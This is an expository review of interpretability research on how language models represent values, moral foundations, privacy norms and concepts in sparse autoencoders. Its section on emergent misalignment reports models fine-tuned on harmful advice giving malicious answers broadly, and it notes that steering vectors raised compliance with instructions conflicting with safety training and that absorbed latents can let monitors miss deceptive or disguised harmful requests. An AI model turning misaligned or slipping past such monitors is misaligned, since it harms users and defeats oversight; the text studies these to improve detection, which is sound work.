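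In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model uses the same vector to express a value unprompted as it does when told to. They collected answers to 26,334 real user queries, with and without an instruction to prioritise one of ten values. Another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and the differences in mean activations gave an "intrinsic" and a "prompted" vector for each value.

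The intrinsic and prompted vectors for each value partly overlapped. Han and colleagues extracted the axis each pair shared and plotted the ten shared axes in the two dimensions where they varied most. The values fell roughly into Schwartz's four groups, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7. The differences between the intrinsic and prompted vectors showed no such structure.

Steering with the intrinsic vectors raised the score for the target value by 1.74 points on a questionnaire with a six-point scale, averaged across five languages, and steering with the prompted vectors raised it by 2.21. When the researchers removed from each vector the part that lay along the other, the intrinsic vectors' effect fell to 0.47 points and the prompted vectors' effect fell to 1.62. The remaining part of the prompted vectors was similar for all ten values. It made models more compliant with instructions in general,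 including some unrelated to values and some that conflicted with their safety training. For values, this partly justifies Wehner and colleagues' worry that an honesty vector might capture what the user asked for instead of the model's own honesty.

"Intrinsic" here means only that no instruction named the value. The study's best evidence about whether values guide behaviour comes from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which players can get ahead by behaving badly. Steering towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering towards benevolence reduced both. Game choices are closer to conduct than questionnaire answers are. But the experiment shows only that adding a vector can influence those choices, and doesn't establish that the model's usual choices depend on that vector.

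### Directions for moral foundations

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. For each of five moral foundations, they computed a direction from about 200 one-sentence scenarios, then tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled. They used as a baseline scenarios that break a social convention without being immoral.

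In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, moral content scored higher than this baseline along the foundation's direction, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The paper's description of the directions as "highly separable" is generous. Even the largest gap gives an AUROC of only about 0.69 if both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and the figures come from whichever layer separated the groups best.

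Since the directions exist in base models, instruction tuning can't have created them. Its effect on them differed between models, making care easier to separate in Llama 3.1 8B and all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5 7B. In 68 of 70 cases, steering along a foundation's direction changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the steering strength. Steering also shifted their stated politics as psychologists would predict, with the group-binding foundations associated with conservatism. People's writing contains the same association, so a model could learn it without holding any political view.

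A model could tell texts about betraying a friend from texts about desecrating a grave by their subject, even if it judged both entirely by harm. The separate directions therefore don't support several moral foundations over a single judgment of harm, although Yu and colleagues interpret them that way.

The angles between the directions are more informative. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each of six moral foundations on small base models, using moral sentences and matched neutral ones. In the main model, the average cosine between the directions for two foundations was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts such as tense and sentiment. The foundation directions therefore overlap but are far from identical. The paper leaves open whether they share a moral component or just emotional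 charge.

Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the predicted division between protecting individuals and binding groups. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which come from different groups. However, six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have had a p-value of 0.10. Abootorabi and colleagues found a hint of the division in two larger models, using a revised list of foundations. With the difference-in-means method, the average cosine was about 0.10 higher within the groups than between them, but they report no significance test.

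Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. If the direction for this dilemma were just a mixture of care and authority, it would lie in the plane spanned by the care and authority directions. On average, only 12 per cent of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its own two foundations, which puts a typical dilemma direction about 70 degrees from that plane. The average for planes of unrelated foundations was 4 per cent. Some of the 70-degree angle is probably due to noise, since each dilemma probe had only about 16 training pairs to fit 2,048 coordinates.

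### A shared direction for misalignment

Evidence that something guides a model should include effects in situations very different from those in its training. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, may also give malicious or dangerous answers to unrelated questions.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found similar misalignment directions in models fine-tuned separately on different data, and could use these directions to suppress misaligned answers across models. This suggests that the different kinds of bad advice had changed something general, perhaps the character the model plays, as we would expect from the Assistant Axis.

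Haseeb and Tahir asked whether the models also shared the parts that produce this direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. For each version, they computed a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of good and bad answers. They then copied the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, one at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far each moved the activation along the direction. Three heads were among the five with the largest effect in every version.

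They then did the reverse, replacing the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the original outputs. The share of misaligned answers fell from 39 to 23 per cent in the medical version, from 51 to 13 per cent in the financial one and from 42 to 11 per cent in the sports one. When they replaced the outputs of random heads from the same layers instead, the shares were 34, 55 and 43 per cent. The answers didn't become less coherent.

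These results come from nine questions with 16 answers each and versions of a single small model. The medical version also wrote all the answer pairs that defined the three directions, which may have increased the overlap. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that the directions may partly capture the content or style of the answers.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) questions how robust the effect is. The researchers alternately trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky and safe financial advice. Only 40 safe examples sharply reduced misaligned answers, and a second round of risky advice didn't bring them back, which at first suggested that the misalignment was shallow. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

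Rao and colleagues also tracked the direction in which training changed the model's added weights. In the first round of risky advice, this direction made a sudden turn of the kind that earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misalignment. It made no such turn in the later rounds, even though the model's behaviour kept changing. These results show that surface features of the data can produce what looks like a change of values, and that an internal marker from one training run may not work in another. They don't show that emergent misalignment is an illusion, since Rao and colleagues did reproduce it.

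### Values that nothing represents

Researchers who study value vectors look for values among the concepts that a network represents explicitly, but a system might also act on a value that it doesn't represent anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the general argument in *Styles of Mental Representation*. A chess player may have an explicit picture of the board, but the player still has to choose a move from it. If every such step needed its own explicit representation, the steps would never end, so at some point the system must respond correctly without one. Dennett calls this kind of knowledge tacit. A network could move its knights correctly without any activation that represents the rule about knights.

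The same could be true of values. An assistant might learn, from different parts of its training, to quote official guidance first, suggest asking a manager, and warn against unfamiliar options. People could reasonably say that it values security over self-direction, even if each habit had its own mechanism and nothing in the network represented that preference. The same assistant might also have a direction that represents security well, but use it only to understand and write about the subject. A developer who examined every concept the network represents would find that direction but miss the assistant's bias towards security.

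Defenders of explicit values can reply that a probe trained on the assistant's cautious and incautious answers might well find a direction that separates the two. But this direction could be a result of the assistant's habits instead of their cause, in which case removing it would leave the caution intact. A weakness of the tacit view is that it's hard to refute. Any failure to find an explicit value might just mean that researchers looked in the wrong place.

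Most of the findings on value vectors fit both views. The circle and the moral foundations are evidence of explicit concepts, which are compatible with the tacit view. Steering shows that strengthening such a concept changes a model's answers, but the model may not rely on the concept without steering. The optimised vectors are more suggestive, because they changed which values Qwen's answers favoured without reproducing the relations between values. This may mean that the answers don't depend on the model's map of values, but the fact that many vectors can have the same effect would explain the result equally well.

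The misalignment experiments test the question more directly, because they remove something from the model and change its behaviour without any special prompt. If suppressing one direction reduces bad answers on many subjects, those answers probably depend on something in common rather than on unrelated habits. But "misaligned" covers many kinds of bad answer, and 11 to 23 per cent of answers were still misaligned after Haseeb and Tahir replaced the heads. A comparable test for an ordinary value would remove the security direction from an assistant and give it tasks that never mention security. If the assistant stayed just as cautious, its caution wouldn't depend on that direction.

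## How one concept splits into many features

The studies of human values started from psychologists' lists and looked for a direction for each value. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of directions from unlabelled activations, and researchers then try to work out what each one represents. If a single latent were active on harmful requests and nothing else, a developer could monitor it without training a probe. In practice, one concept is often spread over many latents, and the latent that seems to match it best can be inactive on cases that plainly belong to it.

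### Training a dictionary

The encoder turns an activation x into a list f of activities, one per latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its activity and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either inactive or active to some positive degree. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

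|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active latents for each input.

This objective doesn't measure meaning. Researchers hope that any passage of text involves only a few of the concepts a network represents, and that the sparsest accurate description of an activation will therefore use those concepts.

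Researchers also have to choose the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, where each activation vector has 768 numbers. The dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. Average squared error fell from 2.72 with the smallest dictionary to 1.14 with the largest, while the number of latents active at once stayed between 35 and 44.

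### From one latent to several

Larger dictionaries add concepts that smaller ones lacked, but they can also split one concept into several latents, which is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite a 2023 example involving base64, a way of writing computer files as text. A small dictionary had one latent for base64 text, while a larger one had three, for letters, for digits and for base64 that encodes ordinary characters.

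Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simpler case in Gemma 2 2B, where one latent was active on words starting with lowercase "l" and another on words starting with capital "L". To detect splits, they trained a probe on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.

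They don't consider this kind of splitting much of a problem, because the pieces are easy to find and together still cover the letter. The same would be true of a "harmful request" latent that split into weapons, fraud and stalking. A developer would have to watch three latents instead of one, but could still catch everything.

### Why sparsity rewards a gap

Absorption is worse because the general latent remains but fails to activate in some special cases. Suppose a network represents a general feature and a special case of it as perpendicular unit vectors, w₁ and w₂. The special case never occurs without the general feature, so the activation is w₁ when the general feature occurs alone and w₁ + w₂ in the special case.

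A faithful dictionary has the latents w₁ and w₂, and it needs both in the special case. A dictionary with the latents w₁ and w₁ + w₂ needs only the merged latent there, so the general latent w₁ stays inactive. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. The encoder can keep the general latent inactive in the special case with a single dot product, because (w₁ − w₂) · x is 1 when x is w₁ and 0 when x is w₁ + w₂.

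Let p be the share of inputs with the general feature alone and q the share with the special case. The average total activity is then

faithful: p + 2q, absorbing: p + q.

The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the absorbing dictionary if the special case ever occurs. Most autoencoders require decoder directions of length 1, which raises the merged latent's activity to √2 and the total to p + 1.41q, but this is still lower than the total without absorption. With p = 0.20 and q = 0.05, the total is 0.27 with absorption and 0.30 without it. TopK limits the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activities, and the absorbing dictionary also uses one fewer latent when the special case occurs.

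Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version in which the merged latent takes over only a fraction δ of the general feature. The total is then p + (2 − δ)q, which falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1, so minimizing it pushes training towards full absorption. They confirmed this in a simulation with the frequencies above. The autoencoder recovered each feature when the features occurred independently, but learned the absorbing solution when one feature occurred only with another.

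Absorption was partial when the data were less tidy. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent still activated in the special case, but at 0.22 instead of 1.00, and it did not activate at all when the general feature was somewhat weaker. The same pattern appeared in a milder form when the special case occurred without the general feature 5 per cent of the time.

### The word "short"

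Spelling is a convenient test for real models because it is clear which words start with S. In one Gemma dictionary of about 16,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was inactive on the word "short", but a different latent that responds to variants of "short" was active.

The "short" latent pointed only about a fifth as much towards "starts with S" as the main latent did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing its contribution sharply reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When the researchers subtracted the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction and removed only the rest, there was no significant effect. The "short" latent was therefore supplying the first-letter information that the general latent normally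 supplies.

To measure how common this is, they train an ordinary linear probe for each letter and find the latents that track that letter, including cases where it is split across several latents. They then take the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of those latents. A word counts as absorbed if one other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's spelling and points at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified words that are absorbed.

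Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and others trained for the study on small Qwen and Llama models. Rates were higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores cases where the main latent is weakly active or several latents share the absorbed feature. It also doesn't work in Gemma's last layers, where the model has already copied the spelling information to another token.

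No dictionary matched the linear probe at recognising first letters. The network's activations still contained the information about "short", so the gap is a defect of the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues warn against relying on single latents as classifiers, particularly for behaviour such as deception, where a developer needs to catch every case.

### Exceptions as special cases

The measurements concern spelling, so extending them to norms is an inference from the algebra. Suppose a network represents "request for help with a break-in" as w₁ and "the owner has authorised it as a security test" as w₂. If w₂ occurs only with w₁, sparsity favours a merged latent for authorised break-ins, and the general latent for break-ins does not activate on them. A developer monitoring the general latent would then miss the requests where somebody needs to check whether the exception applies, including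 those from burglars pretending to be security testers as well as those from real ones.

The general latent would be just as inactive for a special case that made the request worse, such as a plan to break in while children are asleep inside, because the derivation never used the fact that authorisation excuses a break-in. Its inactivity therefore doesn't show that the network treats the exception as making the request acceptable.

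Exceptions aren't usually special cases in the strict sense. People mention authorisation in plenty of harmless requests, for example, so w₂ also occurs without w₁. The simulation with imperfect overlap suggests that this weakens the pressure towards absorption. But a large dictionary can still split the concept by keeping w₁ and w₂ and adding a third latent for the combination. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A large one can have nine, one for each pair, so that a blue square activates one latent instead of two. Authorised break-ins could get their own latent in the same way, with both simpler latents inactive.

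Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that splitting a concept more finely doesn't always separate a special case from the rest of the concept. They treat each latent as the set of inputs that activate it. With ReLU, this set is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the inputs that activate several latents at once form a convex region. Any group of latents that is active on two forbidden requests is therefore also active on a permitted exception that lies between them, however large the dictionary. To separate the exception, a rule has to accept inputs that activate either of two groups of latents. TopK latents can avoid this limit because whether one is active also depends on the values of the others.

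### Dictionaries that resist absorption

If the sparsity objective causes absorption, a different objective might prevent it. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, attribute absorption to scoring each input separately, which lets one concept use different latents on different inputs. They add a penalty calculated over a whole batch. For each latent, the penalty is the square root of the sum of its squared activations across the batch.

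Take 100 inputs, of which 80 have the general feature alone and 20 have the special case, with all latent directions of length 1.

| Penalty | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of activities | 80 + 40 = 120 | 80 + 20√2 ≈ 108 |
| Batch penalty | √100 + √20 ≈ 14.5 | √80 + √40 ≈ 15.3 |

The ordinary penalty is lower for the absorbing dictionary, while the batch penalty is lower for the faithful one. Jin and colleagues apply their batch penalty only between each latent and its nearest neighbour, weighted by how similar the two directions are, to avoid merging unrelated concepts. They prove that the penalty discourages absorption when the general feature is prominent enough relative to the special case. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, 88.1 per cent of the absorbing pairs they checked met this condition.

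The new dictionaries had less absorption and splitting than any other type that reconstructed activations equally well. Results were similar on two 8-billion-parameter models. Matryoshka dictionaries, in which a small subset of latents must reconstruct the activation before larger subsets refine it, had even less of both but reconstructed activations worse. Doubling the batch penalty's chosen strength began to harm reconstruction, and the penalty might also suppress real distinctions between concepts with moderately similar directions.

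In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each specific latent can have a more general parent, and the encoder allows it to be active only if its parent is active too. A parent and child can satisfy this rule without being related in meaning. In one of their dictionaries, a latent for political words such as "Republican" was active only where a latent for times of day and weekdays was also, very weakly, active. The researchers therefore also train the parents to reconstruct the activation on their own before the children refine it, which pushes a parent's direction towards what its children represent.

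On GPT-2 Small, these trees did about as well as Matryoshka dictionaries on absorption and splitting, and both did much better than TopK. The trees reconstructed activations better than either. They also found more parent–child pairs that were related in meaning, although some pairs were still unrelated. However, more of their latents were never active.

A tree would suit a norm whose exceptions apply only to that norm. Consent is harder to place in a tree because it matters to surgery, photographs and publishing a home address. Each latent has only one parent, so a tree would need either a separate consent latent for each norm or a general one outside all of them.

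### Is there a right size?

Both repairs assume that a faithful dictionary exists and can be recovered. Leask and colleagues question this. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further, and they tested the last two properties.

To test whether a small dictionary was complete, researchers inserted latents from a larger one. Some latents made the reconstruction worse because they repeated what the small dictionary already contained, so they had to replace existing latents instead. Others improved the reconstruction, which showed that the small dictionary had been missing information. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary of 768. The smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on text that activated this latent than on other text,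 while the larger dictionary's error was 0.29 higher.

To test whether latents could be divided into smaller parts, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large dictionary, treating them as activations. It represented each direction as a sum of about four "meta-latents" on average. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, fame, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a smaller dictionary trained directly on the network's activations.

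The incompleteness result is hard to dispute. The evidence that latents can be divided is weaker, because the meta-latents explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the latents' directions. Much of what distinguishes Einstein from a generic famous German scientist may be in the unexplained 45 per cent. A network could also represent Einstein near other scientists and still use "Einstein" as a single unit in its later layers. Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task.

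Uniqueness depends on what it means for two latents to be the same. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two common criteria, having the same direction and being active together, can disagree completely. Two latents can have the same direction but never be active together, as when one covers a concept in English and the other covers it in French. It is also possible for latents with perpendicular directions to always be active together. Such disagreements can occur even when the dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. A third criterion, which compares the latents' effects on the model's output, can differ from both.

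They propose a graded measure instead of a yes or no. Each latent gets a weight equal to its average squared activity. An algorithm then distributes the weights of one dictionary over the latents of another, giving priority to pairs that are active on the same text. They compared dictionaries that differed only in their random initialisation. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, two latents from different dictionaries both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". The algorithm assigned 98.75 per cent of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76 per cent of the second's weight. So the first was almost entirely contained in the second, which also covered something else. In an idealised case of absorption, the same method gives the fraction of the general latent that the merged latent has taken over.

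Less active latents also contributed to the mismatch between dictionaries. In three somewhat larger models, less active latents that together carried about 10 per cent of the total weight accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the mismatch. A latent for a rarely used exception would tend to be among them, so a developer who retrained the dictionary might not find it again.

Good scores on standard tests don't settle which dictionary is right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

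### Three ways to cover a curve

Dictionaries might also disagree because a concept isn't a direction. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, asked what happens when an autoencoder has to describe a curved surface with straight directions. Their paper, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three outcomes. For example, the seven days of the week could lie on a ring in a plane, placed so that both coordinates are always positive.

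- In compact capture, two latents serve as the plane's axes. Both are active on every day, and their activities give the position on the ring.
- In shattering, each day has its own latent, and no two are active together.
- In dilution, many latents cover overlapping stretches of the ring. Several are active on any day, but no small group accounts for the whole.

The researchers first built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, and varied how many latents could be active at once. A low limit produced shattering, a moderate limit produced capture, and a high limit produced dilution. They then trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a shape even after the latents far outnumbered the dimensions it occupied. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that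 tracked the last digit, and so were active every tenth year, and others that tracked the decade.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the temperature curve, and a latent for extreme heat is active at the other. Each label is accurate for its part of the curve, but neither shows that the two latents belong to a single scale. The same could happen with the severity of harm, where a developer might find a latent for pranks and another for massacres but none for severity.

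This account would explain several failures of sparse autoencoders. Many different sets of latents can cover the same curve, so retraining may produce a different set that is just as good. Strengthening one latent can push an activation off the curve, which steering along manifolds is meant to avoid. Bhalla and colleagues also grouped latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. This recovered the curves for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed an unexpected one for measurement error in scientific text, whereas grouping latents by the similarity of their directions didn't work. They still regard grouping as a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

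### Curves made of single features

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues reverse the explanation in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (March 2026), showing that curves can appear even when every underlying feature is one-dimensional. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, after excluding very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded only whether each word occurred in a passage. They then trained a small network to compress these 10,000 yes-or-no features into far fewer dimensions and recover them.

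The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, although "January" was a separate feature and nothing in the setup represented a calendar. The circle came from the text, where neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. Overlap between directions is usually a problem because it makes one feature look partly like another, but it helps when two words often occur together. For example, "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so the network can save space by giving them similar directions. Words also clustered by topic when the compression was severe. The clusters faded with more dimensions and returned when training penalised large weights, as language model training usually does.

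If this is how a language model represents months, a dictionary with one latent for each month has the correct units, and "shattering" is the wrong word for that split. The circles of weekdays and months would also be weaker counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis, because each day or month can have its own direction even if those directions form a circle.

The experiment shows that correlations are enough to produce such a circle, but not that they fully explain it in a language model, whose later layers might use a position on the circle to count forward from one month to another. Prieto and colleagues treat structure that appears without correlations as a separate case. Both accounts predict a circle, so the shape of the activations can't distinguish between them, but interventions are more informative. Bhalla and colleagues also found that Llama's answers change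 smoothly under steering along a curve, which suggests that later layers respond to the positions in between. The same experiment with harm could test whether "minor", "serious" and "catastrophic" are three separate features or three points on one scale.

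## Norms made of several conditions

Severity of harm is a single quantity, but many norms depend on a combination of facts, none of which makes an action wrong by itself. A clinic may send blood results to a patient's doctor, and a customer may send payslips to a bank, but the clinic shouldn't send the blood results to the bank. Whether a direction, boundary or region can represent such a norm depends on how its conditions combine and on what the network has already computed from them.

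### Contextual integrity

Many privacy norms combine several conditions. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that protecting privacy means keeping information flows within the norms of a particular context, such as medicine or banking. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, which criticizes the theory, grants that it could explain why people keep a privacy interest in what they do in public or tell someone in confidence. The article also calls it perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

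Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, describe a flow of information by five facts: who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient sends their own medical data to a doctor for a check-up. They argue that nobody can tell whether a flow is proper if any of the five is missing. With all five, one can tell only whether the flow breaks an established norm. Deciding whether a new practice justifies breaking the norm requires separately examining who gains, who loses and what the context is for.

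A review of nine studies that had applied the theory to language models reported that eight had replaced the question of whether a flow of information is appropriate with a simpler one, such as whether sensitive data leaked or whether the model obeyed the law. Photographing a stranger on a train, for example, may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. The simpler questions may also have simpler geometry. Sensitivity could well be a direction, but appropriateness depends on the combination of the type of information, the recipient and the terms on which it is shared.

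### A norm that no line can follow

A norm with only two factors might allow medical data to go to a doctor and financial data to a bank, but not medical data to a bank or financial data to a doctor. Let a be +1 for medical data and −1 for financial data, and let b be +1 for a doctor and −1 for a bank.

| Flow | a | b | ab | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical data to a doctor | 1 | 1 | 1 | permitted |
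| Financial data to a bank | −1 | −1 | 1 | permitted |
| Medical data to a bank | 1 | −1 | −1 | forbidden |
| Financial data to a doctor | −1 | 1 | −1 | forbidden |

Suppose a line separated the verdicts, so that w₁a + w₂b + c was positive for both permitted flows and negative for both forbidden ones. The scores of the two permitted flows add up to 2c, because the values of a and b cancel, so c must be positive. The scores of the two forbidden flows also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No line can satisfy both requirements, and the best line classifies only three of the four flows correctly.

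The permitted and forbidden flows both average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero and gives no direction to project onto or steer along. This is a simple example of holism about reasons, because the fact that data are medical counts in favour of sharing them with a doctor and against sharing them with a bank.

Adding the product ab as a third coordinate turns the permitted flows into (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1), and the forbidden ones into (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1). The plane where the third coordinate is zero separates the two groups. The difference in means is now (0, 0, 2), so even the simplest method would find the right direction.

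A network can compute this coordinate in one step. When both factors are +1 or −1,

ab = (|a + b| − |a − b|) / 2,

and an absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, so four ReLU units are enough. A linear probe would fail before that layer and succeed after it. The example therefore doesn't refute geometric accounts of norms. But it does mean that they depend on whether the model computes the product or only represents the two factors side by side.

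A linear classifier can easily score well on test data without capturing the norm. Suppose three-quarters of the forbidden examples show medical data reaching a bank, because the people who wrote them thought mostly of that violation. If half of all the examples are permitted, the line a − b = 1 classifies 87.5 per cent of them correctly but misses every financial record sent to a doctor.

A model might also have a separate feature for each familiar pairing, as a large dictionary can have one latent for blue squares. A probe could then add up the features for "medical data to a doctor" and "financial data to a bank" even if the model has no general feature for whether the data suits the recipient. A fair test would use each combination equally often and include pairings left out of training, such as school reports sent to a teacher or to a landlord.

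### How many facets a norm needs

A polytope can represent the matching norm without the product. The difference a − b is 0 for both permitted flows and 2 or −2 for the forbidden ones, so two facets, a − b ≤ 1 and b − a ≤ 1, enclose the permitted flows and exclude the forbidden ones.

The number of facets grows quickly if more factors interact in this way. Suppose a flow has n factors, each +1 or −1, and is permitted when their product is +1. This is a parity rule, because the product is +1 when an even number of factors are −1. Half of the 2ⁿ combinations are forbidden, and each needs its own facet.

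To see why, suppose one facet excluded two forbidden combinations. They must differ in at least two factors, because changing a single factor reverses the verdict. Swapping the values of one of those factors between them makes both combinations permitted, but their total score on the facet stays the same because together they still contain the same values. This is impossible, since both scores were above the limit before the swap and neither is above it afterwards. A polytope for parity therefore needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ facets, which is 4 for three factors, 512 for ten and more than 500,000 for twenty. That many are also enough, because one facet can cut off any single corner of a cube.

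The count applies to a polytope drawn directly in the coordinates of the factors. Methods that compute ReLU features first, as the Safety Polytope does, can use far fewer facets. Parity depends only on the number k of factors equal to −1. A weighted sum of the n features max(0, k), max(0, k − 1), and so on up to max(0, k − n + 1) can equal 0 when k is even and 1 when k is odd, so one facet is enough.

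Ordinary exceptions are also far simpler than parity, where changing any one fact always reverses the verdict. In the rule about home addresses, let x be 1 if a text reveals an address and y be 1 if the person has agreed. The rule forbids only (1, 0), which is also the only combination for which x − y exceeds 0.5. Agreement still lowers the sum when there is no address, but this never changes the verdict because the sum is already below the threshold. A weighted sum can also represent an exception to the exception. Suppose agreement doesn't count if someone obtained it by pressure, and let z be 1 for pressure. Then 3x − 2y + z exceeds 1.5 in exactly the forbidden cases.

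Two such rules together can defeat a single boundary. Suppose people must agree separately to the publication of their address and their photograph, and consider four texts:

- One reveals only the address, and the person agreed only to the photograph. It is forbidden.
- One shows only the photograph, and the person agreed only to the address. It is forbidden.
- One contains both, with both agreements. It is permitted.
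- One contains neither, with no agreement. It is permitted.

Together, the two forbidden texts contain one address, one photograph and one agreement of each kind, and so do the two permitted texts. Any weighted sum therefore gives the two pairs the same total, so it cannot score both forbidden texts above both permitted ones. A polytope needs only two facets, one for each rule. It is quite a natural shape for a code of conduct made of many rules with their own exceptions, and the number of facets grows with the number of rules.

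### Can a probe find the norm?

Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, looked for privacy norms in chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They generated 500 pairs of scenarios with the same information but different recipients and terms. In one pair, a doctor discusses Alex's depression with a specialist to plan treatment in the first scenario and with friends at a dinner party in the second. Each prompt asked for a judgment and ended with "From a privacy standpoint, this practice is", and they recorded the activation at the last token.

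Wang and colleagues compared two ways of finding a direction. The first subtracts the activations within each pair and takes the first principal component of the differences. Its AUROC rose above 0.90 in the later layers on their own scenarios, but was only 0.43, slightly worse than chance, on ConfAIde, an existing privacy benchmark. Using three components raised the ConfAIde score to 0.77. The second method, a linear probe trained only on their own scenarios, reached 0.84 on ConfAIde. They conclude that models encode privacy linearly "but not as a single direction".

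Their linear probe contradicts this. It reached 0.84 using only the projection onto its weight vector, which is a single direction, and it did better than three principal components together. The results show only that the first principal component was a bad choice of direction.

The calculation may explain why. As the paper describes it, the procedure subtracts the average difference from each pair's difference before finding the first principal component, which removes what the pairs have in common. If two pairs differ by (3, 1) and (3, −1), subtracting the average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first component is then vertical, even though the horizontal direction distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable in both pairs.

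The probe could also have succeeded even if the models hadn't computed whether the information suited the recipient. A dinner-party gossip setting suggests that sharing almost any private information is inappropriate, so a probe could do well by adding up such signs. To rule this out, the scenarios would need to include some information that was fine to share with the friends but not with the specialist.

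In another experiment, the researchers varied one of three factors (information type, recipient or terms) while holding the other two fixed. For each factor, they wrote 100 base scenarios and filled in five values. For example, the person asking about Jordan's illness could be a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. They then fitted, for each factor, a four-dimensional subspace that best separated its five values. A classifier identified a factor's values almost perfectly from that factor's own subspace, but its accuracy in the other factors' subspaces was 19 to 27 per cent, about what guessing would give. They conclude that models represent the three factors independently.

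The near-perfect scores are weak evidence for this, because the researchers seem to have fitted each subspace to all 500 examples, including those later used to test the classifier. With several thousand coordinates, such a fit could probably separate five random groups too. In a more convincing second test, the main directions for the three factors were closer to perpendicular than directions computed from random thirds of the data. The difference was large in three models and borderline in Mistral.

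But representing a norm's factors independently isn't the same as representing the norm. In the matching example, a and b were perfectly readable and perpendicular, but no linear probe could recover the verdict from them. The experiment doesn't test whether the models also compute something like the product ab.

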